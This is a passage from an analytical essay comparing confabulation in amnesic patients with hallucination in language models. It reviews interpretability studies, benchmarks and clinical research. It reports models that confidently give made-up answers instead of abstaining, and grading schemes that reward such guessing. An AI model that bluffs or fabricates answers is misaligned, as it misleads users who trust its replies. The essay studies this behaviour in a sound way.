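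The *Nature* version adds evidence from real models. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question in SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, and got more than three quarters of them wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained. Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple safeguard on four leading models of late 2025, in which the model answers twice, compares its answers and abstains if they disagree. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this reduced wrong answers but also lowered accuracy from 71 to 61 per cent, so a developer who wanted a good accuracy score would leave the safeguard out.

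So accuracy scores do reward guessing. It is less clear how much of the guessing they cause, because the experiment varied the instructions and the scoring but not the training. One result suggests that unclear rules are only part of the problem. Even when the instructions stated the equivalent of a 3-point penalty, all four models, without the safeguard, scored worse than if they had never answered. Perhaps training under the usual grading had made them likely to guess despite the instructions, or perhaps they estimated their own accuracy poorly.

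Kalai and colleagues compare the models to students who bluff in an exam. Among the clinical descriptions, the closest match is Bonhoeffer's patients, who covered gaps in their memory out of embarrassment. But a bluffing student has some awareness of not knowing the answer and wants to hide it, while a model could guess without that awareness because training makes answers that score well more likely.

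### When a name seems familiar

Some models do abstain after post-training, so something inside them must separate the questions they can answer from those they cannot. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) located part of this in Gemma 2, a small open model from Google. It contains features that respond to whether a name is one the model can recall facts about. (A feature is a pattern of activity in the network that researchers can match to a concept.)

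In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the process further in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first used the model without the chat format, so that it continued a text. Given the start of a sentence about which sport Michael Batkin plays, it added "pickleball". Michael Batkin is not a known sportsman, so the only basis for this answer was that a sport should come next. When the question was put in the chat format, the model's reply was an apology and a statement that it could find no record of him.

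The difference came from a group of features that the researchers labelled "can't answer". The chat format switches them on whatever the question, and an unfamiliar name strengthens them. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "basketball". To test this, the researchers boosted the known-answer features during the Batkin question, and the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened those features during the Jordan question, the model sometimes produced words suggesting uncertainty.

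The arrangement fails if the name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. When researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he had no part in writing. Several of the known-name features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed the known-name features, the model declined to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, when they asked about a less famous researcher.

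Adam Kalai's birthday seems to be the same dangerous kind of question, because his name appears on many papers and the date in very few places. This is a guess, since nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic reported tracing those three dates through DeepSeek-V3. The evidence for the mechanism comes from a handful of questions put to one model. The interventions had to be far stronger than the features' normal activity to have interesting effects, and boosting the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

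### What the studies of 2026 add

Later work supports the distinction between familiarity and knowledge. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) examined a family of Polish models of different sizes. Activity inside the networks separated familiar from unfamiliar names almost perfectly at every size, but only two of the models' 2,520 answers were "I don't know". The number of familiar athletes about whom the models had reliable knowledge rose from 0 to 19 out of 42 as the models grew, and none of the measures of internal activity tracked that improvement. A model can therefore contain a good familiarity signal that has almost no effect on whether it abstains. Even if the signal did affect abstention, it would be a poor guide to what the model knows.

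In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) reports evidence against the idea that models abstain by default. Kazei put 784 questions to Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. It declined 147, all of them about events after its training text ended. Nearly all the questions about those later events mention a year. On 153 obscure questions about earlier events, the model got about two thirds wrong and never declined. For example, it confidently named the wrong actor as the winner of Best Actor at the 1968 Oscars, which Rod Steiger won. Kazei concludes that abstention in this model depends on the date in the question, not on uncertainty about the answer.

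Kazei also looked for a feature specific to false answers and did not find one. A false answer looked like the model's ordinary attempt to answer, but without the fact. Pushing the network's internal state toward abstention made every answer begin like a refusal, but only about a third became refusals. The rest returned to giving an answer. Pushing it the opposite way turned most of the refusals into false answers and left the correct answers intact. This suggests that the direction controls how the reply begins and has little to do with what the model knows.

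In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the same choice in ten open models from five developers. Before a model produces its first token, it gives every possible token a score. The researchers took the highest score among tokens that would begin an answer and subtracted the highest among tokens that would begin an abstention:

Δ = z(answer) − z(abstain)

If Δ is positive, the model leans towards answering. The sign of Δ matched what the model then did in 97.6 per cent of cases. The unanswerable questions included some with no definite answer and some whose answer was missing from an accompanying text. Δ was lower on average for these questions than for answerable ones, so the network contained information about answerability. But Δ was still not negative for 27 per cent of them, with a range from 11 per cent in the best model to 41 per cent in the worst.

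Timing helps explain this. A network processes a question in a series of layers, and the parts that favour answering are concentrated in earlier layers than the parts that favour abstaining. The push to answer builds through about the first 80 per cent of the layers, whether the model ends up answering or abstaining. It then drops sharply if the model successfully abstains, but when the model gives a false answer, the push keeps rising for a while and the correction comes too late. When Nguyen and colleagues moderately strengthened the parts that favour abstaining, the rate of unsupported answers fell from 29.6 to 19.7 per cent, but needless abstentions rose from 32.0 to 41.5 per cent. Their account explains why models answer unanswerable questions, not why they get answerable ones wrong, so it does not directly cover Karpathy's paper or the 1968 Oscars.

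These results are hard to reconcile with the Anthropic study. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to decline by default unless something triggers an answer, while the open models seem to attempt an answer unless something stops them. Some of the disagreement may come from the considerable differences in method. But companies also train their models differently, and nothing about predicting the next token requires either default. I would not expect a default that one company trained into one model to be a property of language models in general, and the 2026 results are a good reason to stop describing it as one.

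### Compared with a patient's monitoring

According to Schnider's theory, patients who act on false memories never receive the signal that would have made them doubt those memories. In the models that Nguyen and colleagues studied, a signal against answering usually arises, but it is too weak or too late to change the outcome. This is closer to strategic retrieval theory's account of CA, because she may still have the knowledge that would have ruled out her answer.

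In Schnider's picture task, confused patients mistake a familiar drawing for a repeat. Claude 3.5 Haiku made a similar error with Karpathy, when the familiarity signal from his name counted as evidence that an answer was available. The similarity ends there, because a model that gets a birthday wrong has not confused an old situation with a current one, as the patients have.

The monitoring Moscovitch describes checks a candidate memory, whereas the familiarity signal responds to the name in the question and so cannot reject a particular wrong answer. A person who thought of the image recognition paper might remember who wrote it and try again. Models can do something like this, for instance by producing two answers and comparing them, but that procedure is separate from the familiarity mechanism.

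### Two published claims about the likeness

de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, argue that human and machine confabulation are alike mainly in observable behaviour. Both fill gaps and produce coherent accounts, but the mechanisms are fundamentally different, because language models have no memory of lived events and no executive control. The evidence on mechanisms supports them. Their description of the shared behaviour is less secure, since gap-filling is a disputed explanation of what patients do.

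De Boer and colleagues also list "no built-in fact-checking or awareness of veracity" as a property of language models. This is right if it means that no part of the network compares a sentence with the world. But human monitoring doesn't do that either; it compares a memory with other memories, and can accept a false one. If a check is any process that affects whether a doubtful answer comes out, many models have one, and researchers can strengthen or weaken it. De Boer and colleagues partly allow for this when they credit newer models with rudimentary self-monitoring. Their qualifier "built-in" is useful because the check comes from training and varies from model to model.

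Borrill (2026), in *The Semantic Arrow of Time, Part IV*, goes much further and calls the parallel between hallucination and Korsakoff confabulation formal, not metaphorical. The paper is about systems that commit to each change without checking back, which also include file synchronisation and email. A language model cannot take back a token once it has produced it, and Borrill describes Korsakoff patients as producing memories without reviewing them.

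A formal parallel would have to match the parts of one system to the parts of the other so that the relations between the parts carry over, as adding exponents matches multiplying powers of ten. Borrill offers a table of five properties and a proposition, in words, about language models, but no such matching. Some rows of the table do not match even informally. One pairs the patient's belief with the fluency of the model's prose. Another gives the root causes as hippocampal damage and network architecture, which are different causes. Hippocampal damage is also doubtful as the root cause in patients, because Schnider and his critics agree that losing the hippocampus does not by itself make a patient confabulate.

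Borrill's explanation also wrongly implies that every system that produces tokens in one direction should hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and produces "I don't know" for everything else. It could print its replies one token at a time and still would not hallucinate. They also note that human speakers produce one word at a time, and their theorem does not depend on next-word prediction. The safeguard in the *Nature* paper catches some errors by having the same model compare its own answers, although Borrill holds that only an outside observer can detect them. Without the formal claim, only a resemblance in behaviour remains, much as de Boer and colleagues describe it.

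### A check lost and a check added

Doctors can describe CA's trouble as the loss of an ability. Before her illness, she could presumably tell a childhood sore throat from the start of a serious disease, and healthy people her age still can. When Schnider's patients recover, their scores on the picture task return to normal. Doctors can therefore compare a patient with other people and with the patient's own past.

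A language model, by contrast, readily invents a sport for Michael Batkin straight after pretraining, and learns to abstain only later, if its developers train it to. When Meta trained Llama 3, it found questions the model answered confidently but wrongly and taught it to decline them. Kazei found no description of a similar step for Qwen3 or Gemma. In Kazei's tests, the internal state of a small Llama model also predicted whether its answer would be correct much better than the internal states of the Qwen3 and Gemma models did. This fits the idea that training installed part of a check, but the comparison cannot establish it because the three models differ in many other ways.

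People also have to learn when to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues remark that they mostly learn this outside school, where a confident mistake has consequences. But an adult patient had learned it before the illness, so the patient can still be compared with their earlier self.

In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning (training that rewards preferred outputs) and matched it less closely afterwards. Later training can evidently damage something useful, but this does not by itself make the pretrained model a healthy earlier state. A model with good probabilities can still make false statements, because the reader sees only the answer it picked and not how probable that answer was.

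Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide a closer counterpart to an injury in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*. They asked seven models whether they could answer certain questions correctly, then compared the replies with the models' performance. After the models were trained on new facts, accuracy rose in all seven, but self-judgement got worse in six. Most of the declines were small, but Qwen2.5-3B's score for telling the questions it could answer from those it couldn't had the largest drop, from 0.74 to 0.52, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Training its self-judgement afterwards raised the score above its original level and kept nearly all of the gain in accuracy.

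In this case, later training did break a working check, though the check had only worked moderately well. The training was ordinary and gave Qwen2.5-3B more knowledge, but the model's self-judgement did not keep up. This differs from amnesia, in which a patient loses memories along with the ability to check them.

Researchers can also damage a model deliberately. *Do I Know This Entity?* describes interventions that made a model invent facts about unknown names when it would otherwise have declined, and *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports that such interventions can suppress abstention as easily as they induce it. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the parts of their networks that favour abstaining, more decisions flipped from abstaining to answering (17.1 per cent) than the other way (7.8 per cent), as expected. But removing the parts that favour answering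 shifted decisions even more heavily towards answering (31.7 per cent against 3.4). This greater inclination to answer after either kind of damage looks a little like that of a patient with a damaged check on their answers, except that the undamaged models were already answering more than a quarter of the unanswerable questions.

A language model has no healthy earlier state to restore, and the part that seems broken may never have been built. The standard for a good answer also has to come from elsewhere. CA's account of her illness was wrong whatever the doctor hoped to hear, but whether a model should guess at 40 per cent confidence depends on how serious an error would be. Someone has to decide that and train or instruct the model accordingly. The question about Adam Kalai's birthday set a standard by asking for a date only if the model knew it. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates,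 so it did not meet that standard.

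## Which questions draw false answers from patients and from models

DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, though it had no reliable one. In the plainest sense, it filled a gap, and Edwards recommended the word "confabulation" in 2023 because he thought the human brain does the same. His view matched the American Psychiatric Association's 1994 diagnostic manual, DSM-IV, which described confabulation as reciting imaginary events "to fill gaps in memory". In 1996, Schnider and colleagues quoted that description and said the idea was plausible but nobody had formally explored it.

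If patients simply fill gaps in memory, they should give false answers whenever they have no memory of what is asked. An examiner can test this by asking about something nobody could remember.

### Who is Princess Lolita?

It is hard to be sure that a patient has no memory of the answer to a question. Schnider and colleagues describe a 1977 attempt by Mercer and others, who used questions so difficult that most healthy people would say "I don't know". In a second session, the examiner repeated the questions a patient had not answered, and pretended that the patient had answered them the first time but that the examiner had forgotten to write the answers down. Patients who confabulated more did not answer more of these questions. But Mercer's team could only assume that the patients didn't know the answers, and the examiner's false claim put pressure on them to say something, so the test measured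 suggestibility as well as any tendency to fill gaps.

Schnider's group avoided both problems by including questions about invented things. Their questionnaire had 30 questions about people, places and rare words. Half were about real things, such as Prince Charles, Los Angeles and a gazelle. The rest were about things the researchers had invented, for example "Who is Princess Lolita?" and "What is a water-cove?" The examiner asked patients only to answer as well as they could.

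Five patients who had acted on their false memories answered an average of 3.2 of the test's 15 invented questions. Ten other amnesic patients averaged 1.1, and twelve healthy volunteers averaged 0.8. The differences were not significant (p = 0.50), meaning chance alone would produce differences at least this large about half the time. Schnider and colleagues concluded that neither kind of confabulation comes from an indiscriminate tendency to fill gaps.

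Patients varied widely, which the averages don't show. The averages, medians and ranges in the paper are enough to work out how many invented questions each patient answered. The five who acted on their false memories answered 0, 0, 1, 7 and 8. Of the other ten, seven answered none and the rest answered 2, 3 and 6. No healthy volunteer answered more than three. So two of the five patients treated about half of the invented things as real, and the other three behaved like healthy people. With groups this small, a statistical test can detect only a very consistent difference, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that the groups are alike.

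The individual patients are better evidence than the group comparison. The woman who packed her suitcase to go and feed her little boy answered only one invented question. A 45-year-old man with a head injury from a motorcycle accident answered none, although he mixed true stories with entirely invented ones and once went into a doctor's office to ask for the telephone so that he could arrange that afternoon's deer hunt. The woman who produced 37 intrusions in the word-list test, and who never confabulated in conversation, answered six. The 45-year-old's case alone shows that, whatever the size of the groups, someone can confabulate and act on it without a general habit of answering every question.

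### The evidence on the other side

In 2012, Nahum and colleagues gave the same kind of questionnaire to 25 amnesic patients, and only five answered any invented question. Across the two studies, amnesic patients answered 42 of 600 invented questions, or 7 per cent, while healthy volunteers in the 1996 study answered between 5 and 6 per cent. The 2012 patients also took a separate questionnaire about their lives and general knowledge, which included real questions that nobody could be expected to answer. False answers to those were so rare that the researchers did not analyse them separately.

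Yet the same study contains the best evidence for gap-filling. Patients who answered more of the invented questions also gave more false answers on the separate questionnaire, with a correlation of 0.69 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The relation held when the researchers left out the questions about general knowledge, so it was not just due to similarity between the two tests. The best combination of predictors was the number of invented questions a patient answered, which came first, and errors in a drawing task. Together they accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in false answers. Nahum and colleagues concluded that a tendency to fill gaps, conscious or not, underlies some of the false memories that come up in conversation.

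This evidence depends heavily on one man. Fifteen patients took both questionnaires, and eleven answered no invented questions. The man who said he was a spy gave the most answers on both, 5 to the invented questions and 21 on the other questionnaire. Without him, the correlation in the paper's patient-by-patient results drops from 0.69 to about 0.30. Among 14 people, a correlation that large would appear by chance about three times in ten. The 87 per cent comes from an even smaller analysis, of about a dozen patients. Among the other 14, one woman gave 15 false answers about her life and general knowledge but answered only one invented question, and a man who answered three invented questions gave just two false answers elsewhere.

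A man with such widespread damage to memory and thinking may well fill gaps indiscriminately, but the study gives little reason to think the other patients do.

### Which gaps people expect to fill

Dalla Barba and La Corte go further and write that data have "disconfirmed" the gap-filling hypothesis. They argue that patients don't confabulate about every subject on which their memory is poor. Patients also don't confabulate when a gap is unavoidable, as when an examiner asks how they spent 13 March 1985 or which president Mexico had in 1975. Both healthy people and confabulating patients answer "I don't know" to such questions.

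This refutes the claim that patients will fill any gap. It is much weaker evidence against Bonhoeffer's version, in which patients cover a gap out of embarrassment. People aren't embarrassed to have forgotten an ordinary day decades ago, or never to have heard of Princess Lolita, but they may be embarrassed not to know where they are or what they did yesterday. If embarrassment is the cause, patients should say "I don't know" to questions that a healthy person couldn't answer either, and give false answers to questions that a healthy person could, which is roughly what they do.

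Arnold Pick compared the mind's automatic filling of gaps to the way the eye fills its blind spot from the surrounding scene. This comparison is also compatible with the test results. When asked about yesterday, a patient can fill the gap from thousands of past dinners and working days, but there is almost nothing to draw on for a question about a water-cove.

If the hypothesis is rescued in this way, it predicts very little that other theories don't. Dalla Barba's own theory, in which patients mistake a habit for a single event, also predicts false answers about yesterday and none about Princess Lolita, without assuming that patients want to cover anything. So does any theory in which a cue must bring up a memory before the patient can mistake that memory for the right one. Questions about invented princesses can't distinguish these theories, but questions about invented events in a patient's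 own recent life, such as what a nonexistent nurse told them that morning, might. A healthy person would expect to know the answer, but no habit would supply one.

Some patients may be exceptions to the rule that patients admit unavoidable gaps. Dalla Barba and La Corte cite a 2009 case report with the question about 13 March 1985 in its title. It describes a case of "confabulatory hypermnesia". Hypermnesia means abnormally good memory, so the name suggests that the patient answered that question. The two patients from 1996 who answered seven and eight invented questions also seem to be exceptions. "Disconfirmed" is right for gap-filling as a general explanation, but too strong if it means that no patient fills gaps.

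Schnider and colleagues found that some patients produced false words only in their earliest memory tests, while others began to do so only after several months. The researchers thought producing false words might be a normal way of coping with a poor memory. If so, the same patient might fill a gap in one month and admit it in another, and a single questionnaire session would miss the change.

### Yesterday's dinner and the president of Mexico

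Patients give far more false answers about their own lives than about general knowledge, a larger difference than a general tendency to fill gaps would suggest. Nahum and colleagues counted false answers about a patient's own experiences and present situation (episodic) separately from those about general knowledge (semantic). Nineteen patients gave an average of 6.1 false episodic answers and 0.8 false semantic ones. Eighteen of the 19 gave at least one false episodic answer, but only five gave any false semantic answers. The man with the spy stories gave about a third of the false semantic answers.

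These are raw counts, and the paper does not give the number of questions in each part, so 6.1 against 0.8 does not mean that patients are nearly eight times as likely to give a false answer about their own lives. The episodic part also included questions about the date and the place, which disoriented patients nearly always get wrong. Without those questions, the episodic average fell from 8.7 to 4.3 among patients who acted on their confabulations and from 4.5 to 1.7 among the others. Both averages were still higher than the semantic averages for the same groups, which were 1.3 and 0.5.

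*Distorted Temporal Consciousness and Preserved Knowing Consciousness in Confabulation* (La Corte, George and colleagues, 2011) describes a patient, TA, who had lasting amnesia after an aneurysm ruptured on an artery supplying the right side of his brain. He confabulated about his past, the date and place, and what he would be doing in future. He did not confabulate about general knowledge, even when asked about the future of the world at large. Dalla Barba and La Corte give the example of asking what medical breakthrough is likely in the next ten years. Nobody remembers the next ten years, so every answer is in a sense invented, but amnesic patients answer as sensibly as anyone else. TA had difficulty with his own place in time rather than with questions that call for imagination.

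Patients sometimes confabulate about general knowledge too. Moscovitch's and Gilboa's groups found that patients put wrong details into historical events and fairy tales. The form of the question may account for much of this. Answering "Who was president?" takes one name, which a patient either knows or doesn't, while telling the story of Snow White takes dozens of details, any of which could come from a different story by mistake. A short questionnaire may therefore make patients' general knowledge look more reliable than it is.

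Language models' best-known errors are about public facts, such as Kalai's birthday, Karpathy's papers and the Oscar winners of 1968. Patients make the fewest errors on such questions, and a patient who didn't know the answer would probably say so. Part of this contrast comes from what examiners ask. They test language models almost entirely on impersonal questions, because graders can look up the answers. But patients and models also have different information to draw on. An amnesic patient learned most of their general knowledge long before the illness, often by meeting the same facts hundreds of times, but has lost the last day or the last year. A chatbot's nearest equivalent to a recent past is the conversation so far, which the software feeds back into the network with every new token, at least until the conversation becomes too long. The chatbot can therefore use what it produced earlier,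 though it can still contradict it. Its knowledge is weakest on facts that were rare in the training text.

Patients and models both do well on material they have met many times. But that familiar material also leads Dalla Barba's patients into error, as when they report their usual dinner as the one they had last night. Claude 3.5 Haiku made a comparable error when it credited Karpathy with a famous paper by other people. The three birthdays given for Kalai seem different. They were well-formed dates, but there is no sign that any of them came from another period of his life, as CA's sore throat may have come from another period of hers.

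### The same test on models

Researchers have also asked models about nonexistent things. HalluLens, a set of tests from 2025, includes such questions, which a model should decline to answer. As with the question about Princess Lolita, nobody has to guess whether the answer is stored. The question about Michael Batkin's sport was similar, and whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answered it depended on the chat format, whereas no patient's answers are known to depend so completely on the layout of a questionnaire.

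For the leading models of late 2026, the most useful figures concern real facts. They come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of difficult factual questions from a firm that compares AI models. The questions cover business, health, law, software, the sciences and the humanities. The firm calculates what it calls a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

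The denominator leaves out correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model answers wrongly when it does not answer correctly. This is close to a rate of guessing, and differs from how often a user would get a wrong answer. In October 2026, for example, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58 per cent of the questions correctly and only about 5 per cent wrongly. Its published rate was 11 per cent, which is roughly 5 divided by the remaining 42.

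Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports how often models give a wrong answer when they don't have the right one. The rate is 4 per cent for the slightly older Gemini 4 Argon and 50 per cent for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The firm also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With that score and one other figure, one can work out the rest for several models:

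| Model | Correct, % of all questions | Wrong, % of all questions | Wrong, % of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | about 12 | about 57 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65 | about 17 | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | about 5 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | about 48 | about 2 | 4 |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score of any model in the test, although it guesses on more than half of the questions it cannot answer correctly. There are few such questions, so the guesses do little to lower its score. The tiny LFM3-1.7B guesses on only 8 per cent of the questions it cannot answer correctly, one of the three lowest rates. How much a model knows and how readily it guesses are evidently separate matters, much as they were for the two patients diagnosed with amnesia, one of whom answered eight invented questions and the other none.

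These rates also change quickly. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. When the test first appeared, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models gave correct answers only slightly more often than wrong ones. A year later, Fable 5.2 gives more than six correct answers for every wrong one, even though the firm has since removed questions that had become too easy. A general claim that language models fill gaps therefore needs to specify the model and the month. Grading that rewards guessing gives developers a reason to leave the habit in place, but the Gemini figures show that they don't have to.

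Comparing GPT-6 Astra's 50 per cent with the patients' 7 per cent does not show that only models fill gaps, because the questions were too different. A wrong answer about a real fact does not necessarily fill a gap in memory, since the model may have learned something false from its training text or confused two similar cases. Mercer's test had the same weakness, which is why Schnider's group asked about an invented princess. A fair comparison would ask patients and models the same questions about invented things.

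### Kopelman's types as measurements

Counting false answers doesn't show what they are like. *The Character of Confabulation*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), tries to measure this, starting from Kopelman's 1987 clinical distinction between spontaneous and provoked confabulation. It describes spontaneous confabulations as confident, elaborate and internally coherent, and provoked ones as briefer wrong answers to direct questions. It replaces the clinician's judgement with three measurements.

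One is entropy, which stands in for confidence of delivery. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of each token. If a model is nearly certain of the next token, H is close to 0. If it is equally divided between two years of birth, H is 1, and between eight years it is 3. The researchers treat low entropy as confidence. The elaboration ratio is a proxy for how much story surrounds an answer. The last measurement is the gap between the confidence a model reports and its actual confidence, which they treat as a sign that self-monitoring has failed. They use these measurements to sort each answer into one of six categories.

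The researchers tested this on 200 answers to quiz questions from the TriviaQA collection. The answers came from a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, a version of Alibaba's Qwen that DeepSeek had trained to reason. With reasoning switched off, the model refused to answer 69 per cent of the questions and got 3 per cent right. When it wrote out a chain of reasoning first, it attempted every question and got 17 per cent right, but it confabulated on 66 per cent. The paper classes these confabulations as spontaneous (29 per cent of all questions) or provoked (37 per cent).

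The model switched from refusing to answering even though its stored knowledge was the same in both conditions. Its chain of reasoning mostly led to an answer, whereas strategic retrieval in people works as a check on candidate answers. The model had known the answers to some of the questions it refused, since correct answers rose by 14 percentage points. But wrong answers rose by at least 38 points, or nearly three for each extra correct one. Gemini 4 Carbon shows a similar but weaker effect. According to Artificial Analysis, its guessing rate was only 4 per cent at medium reasoning effort, against 11 per cent at high. Two models are too few to establish a rule, and GPT-6 Astra guessed much less than its predecessor with both at their maximum setting.

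The clinical labels add less than *The Character of Confabulation* suggests. A test that counts refusals separately can already distinguish a model that refuses two thirds of questions from one that fabricates answers to two thirds, although, as the paper argues, both can have the same accuracy. By Artificial Analysis's formula, the hallucination rate of the paper's model would be at most 29 per cent with reasoning off and at least 80 per cent with it on. The paper partly concedes the point by describing its contribution as a name for a shift between behaviours that benchmarks lump together.

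A more basic problem is the word "spontaneous". Kopelman's spontaneous confabulations came unasked, but every answer in this experiment was provoked by a quiz question, and the software does not run the network until someone supplies text. A quiz also has no counterpart to Schnider's stricter test, whether the patient acts on the false memory. Counting false statements that the question did not ask for would keep something of the original idea. If a user asks who won an Oscar and a model adds an invented remark from the acceptance speech, the question provoked the name but not the remark. An elaboration ratio might capture some of this, but only if it separated unrequested claims from mere length.

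Elaborateness is a doubtful sign of whether a confabulation is spontaneous or provoked. Earlier definitions had described spontaneous confabulations as "grandiose" or "elaborate", which Schnider and colleagues called arbitrary in 1996. They based their objection on cases, not a measurement. The man with the deer hunt told plain stories about his ordinary pastimes and acted on them. The 53-year-old woman who placed her hospital in another city told bizarre stories, but only in reply to questions, and never acted on them. By the criteria in the ICML paper, she might well count as the spontaneous case and he as the provoked one. Nahum and colleagues later stopped treating "provoked" as a single category because false words in a memory test and false answers in conversation were unrelated in their patients.

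Entropy also doesn't correspond to anything a clinician observes. A doctor judges a patient's confidence from voice and manner, while a reader has only a chatbot's wording, and "He was born in 1931" reads the same whether the model gave that year a probability of 0.9 or 0.1. Entropy is a useful measure of this hidden uncertainty, arguably more useful than a measure of tone, but it doesn't measure how confident an answer sounds.

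The researchers checked their categories against 50 answers they had labelled by hand and found an agreement of κ = 0.71. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so if two sets of labels would match 30 per cent of the time by luck, they would need to match about 80 per cent of the time to reach 0.71. That is respectable for six categories, although 50 answers leave only about eight per category. This shows that the three measurements can reproduce human labels for a model's answers. Agreement about a model's answers cannot show whether those labels pick out the same things as Kopelman's do in patients.

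A more direct approach would be to give people and models the same test. Šardi and Repovš (2025) propose one in *Development and Validation of a Paradigm for Eliciting Confabulation*. They start from a well-known memory experiment in which people study a list of related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "tired", and later remember "sleep", which was not on it. They want to replace the lists with ambiguous or misleading cues to long-term memory, so that people have to check what comes to mind before answering. Language models would get parallel tasks, and the researchers expect them to confabulate more as the prompts become vaguer. The plan has no results yet and doesn't mention amnesic patients, for whom healthy volunteers are a poor substitute. On the invented questions of 1996, healthy volunteers scored from 0 to 3 and patients from 0 to 8.

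## Whether a false answer persists under repetition, correction and action

Patients repeat their false answers more often than DeepSeek-V3 did with Adam Kalai's birthday, but many of those answers change or disappear over time. In *A longitudinal study of confabulation*, Dalla Barba, Brazzarola and colleagues asked 13 confabulating amnesic patients the same 165 questions twice, on average about a year apart. The patients gave 471 confabulated answers in the first session and 396 in the second, a difference that could be due to chance.

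When patients had confabulated on a question, they confabulated on it again a year later 44.7 per cent of the time. The overall rate in the second session was about 18 per cent (396 of 2,145 answers), so patients were much more likely to give a false answer to a question if they had done so before. Part of the difference arose because some questions were harder than others, and those about personal events drew the most false answers in both sessions. Raters also sorted the answers by type, for example habits recalled as single events, or real events moved to the wrong time. Of the repeated confabulations, 72.9 per cent were of the same type. About a third of the original false answers were therefore followed a year later by another of the same type (0.447 × 0.729 = 0.33), though the content could differ. For example, a man who said he went to work yesterday, and a year later said he had dinner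 at home, would have given the same type of answer twice.

Patients differ a lot in how persistent their confabulations are. In 1990, the group tested a patient, CA, presumably the woman with the sore throat, in several sessions. She confabulated again on 91 per cent of the questions, and 78 per cent of her answers had the same type of content.

### Asking a model ten times

Researchers can ask a model the same question in separate conversations, so that earlier answers don't affect later ones. The answers may still differ, because the software usually picks each token partly at random, based on a number called the random seed. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines confabulations as claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the seed. For example, when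 asked about the target of the drug sotorasib under identical instructions, a model sometimes gave the right variant of a protein, ending in C, and sometimes a wrong one, ending in D. The definition excludes errors that a model makes consistently because its training text contained them.

To detect confabulations, they had the model answer each question ten times and used a second program to group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. The semantic entropy is then

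H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the answers in group i. (A fuller version also uses the probabilities the model gave to its answers.) If ten answers split into groups of 6, 3 and 1, H is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90. If all ten mean the same, H is 0, and if all ten differ, it is about 2.30. The entropy in *The Character of Confabulation* measures the spread over next tokens instead, so it can be high just because a model has several ways of wording one answer.

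Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy, which groups a model's repeated answers by meaning and measures how much they vary, on 30 combinations of tasks and models, all of them now old. When a wrong answer was compared with a right one, the wrong one had the higher semantic entropy about 79 per cent of the time, against 69 per cent for an entropy measure that ignored meaning. The grouping sometimes failed, as when it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers to a question about when a television service began. A more serious limitation is that a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times scores 0, the same as a model that is right ten times.

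### Two definitions of one word

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use "confabulation" to include errors that semantic entropy misses, although Yarin Gal also co-wrote the semantic entropy paper. They take a question that a model has answered wrongly and ask it again in up to 30 rephrasings, varying the instructions and the settings for the random choice of tokens. If the model answers every version wrongly and never admits uncertainty, they call the error a confabulation. If it answers any version correctly, they call the error a semantic illusion. The term "semantic illusion" comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People readily answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's.

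The two definitions look like opposites, but they overlap:

| Answers when the question is repeated | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same wrong answer every time | Not a confabulation | Confabulation | 0 |
| A different wrong answer every time | Confabulation | Confabulation | High |
| Sometimes right, sometimes wrong | Confabulation when wrong | Semantic illusion | Depends on the split |

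DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays count as confabulations under both definitions, unless some rephrasing would have produced the real date or an "I don't know". The sotorasib answers fit only the older definition, which is still in use. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Li and Du, 2026) describes confabulated answers as arbitrary or inconsistent across repeated attempts, and takes the inconsistency as a sign that the model has no stable belief.

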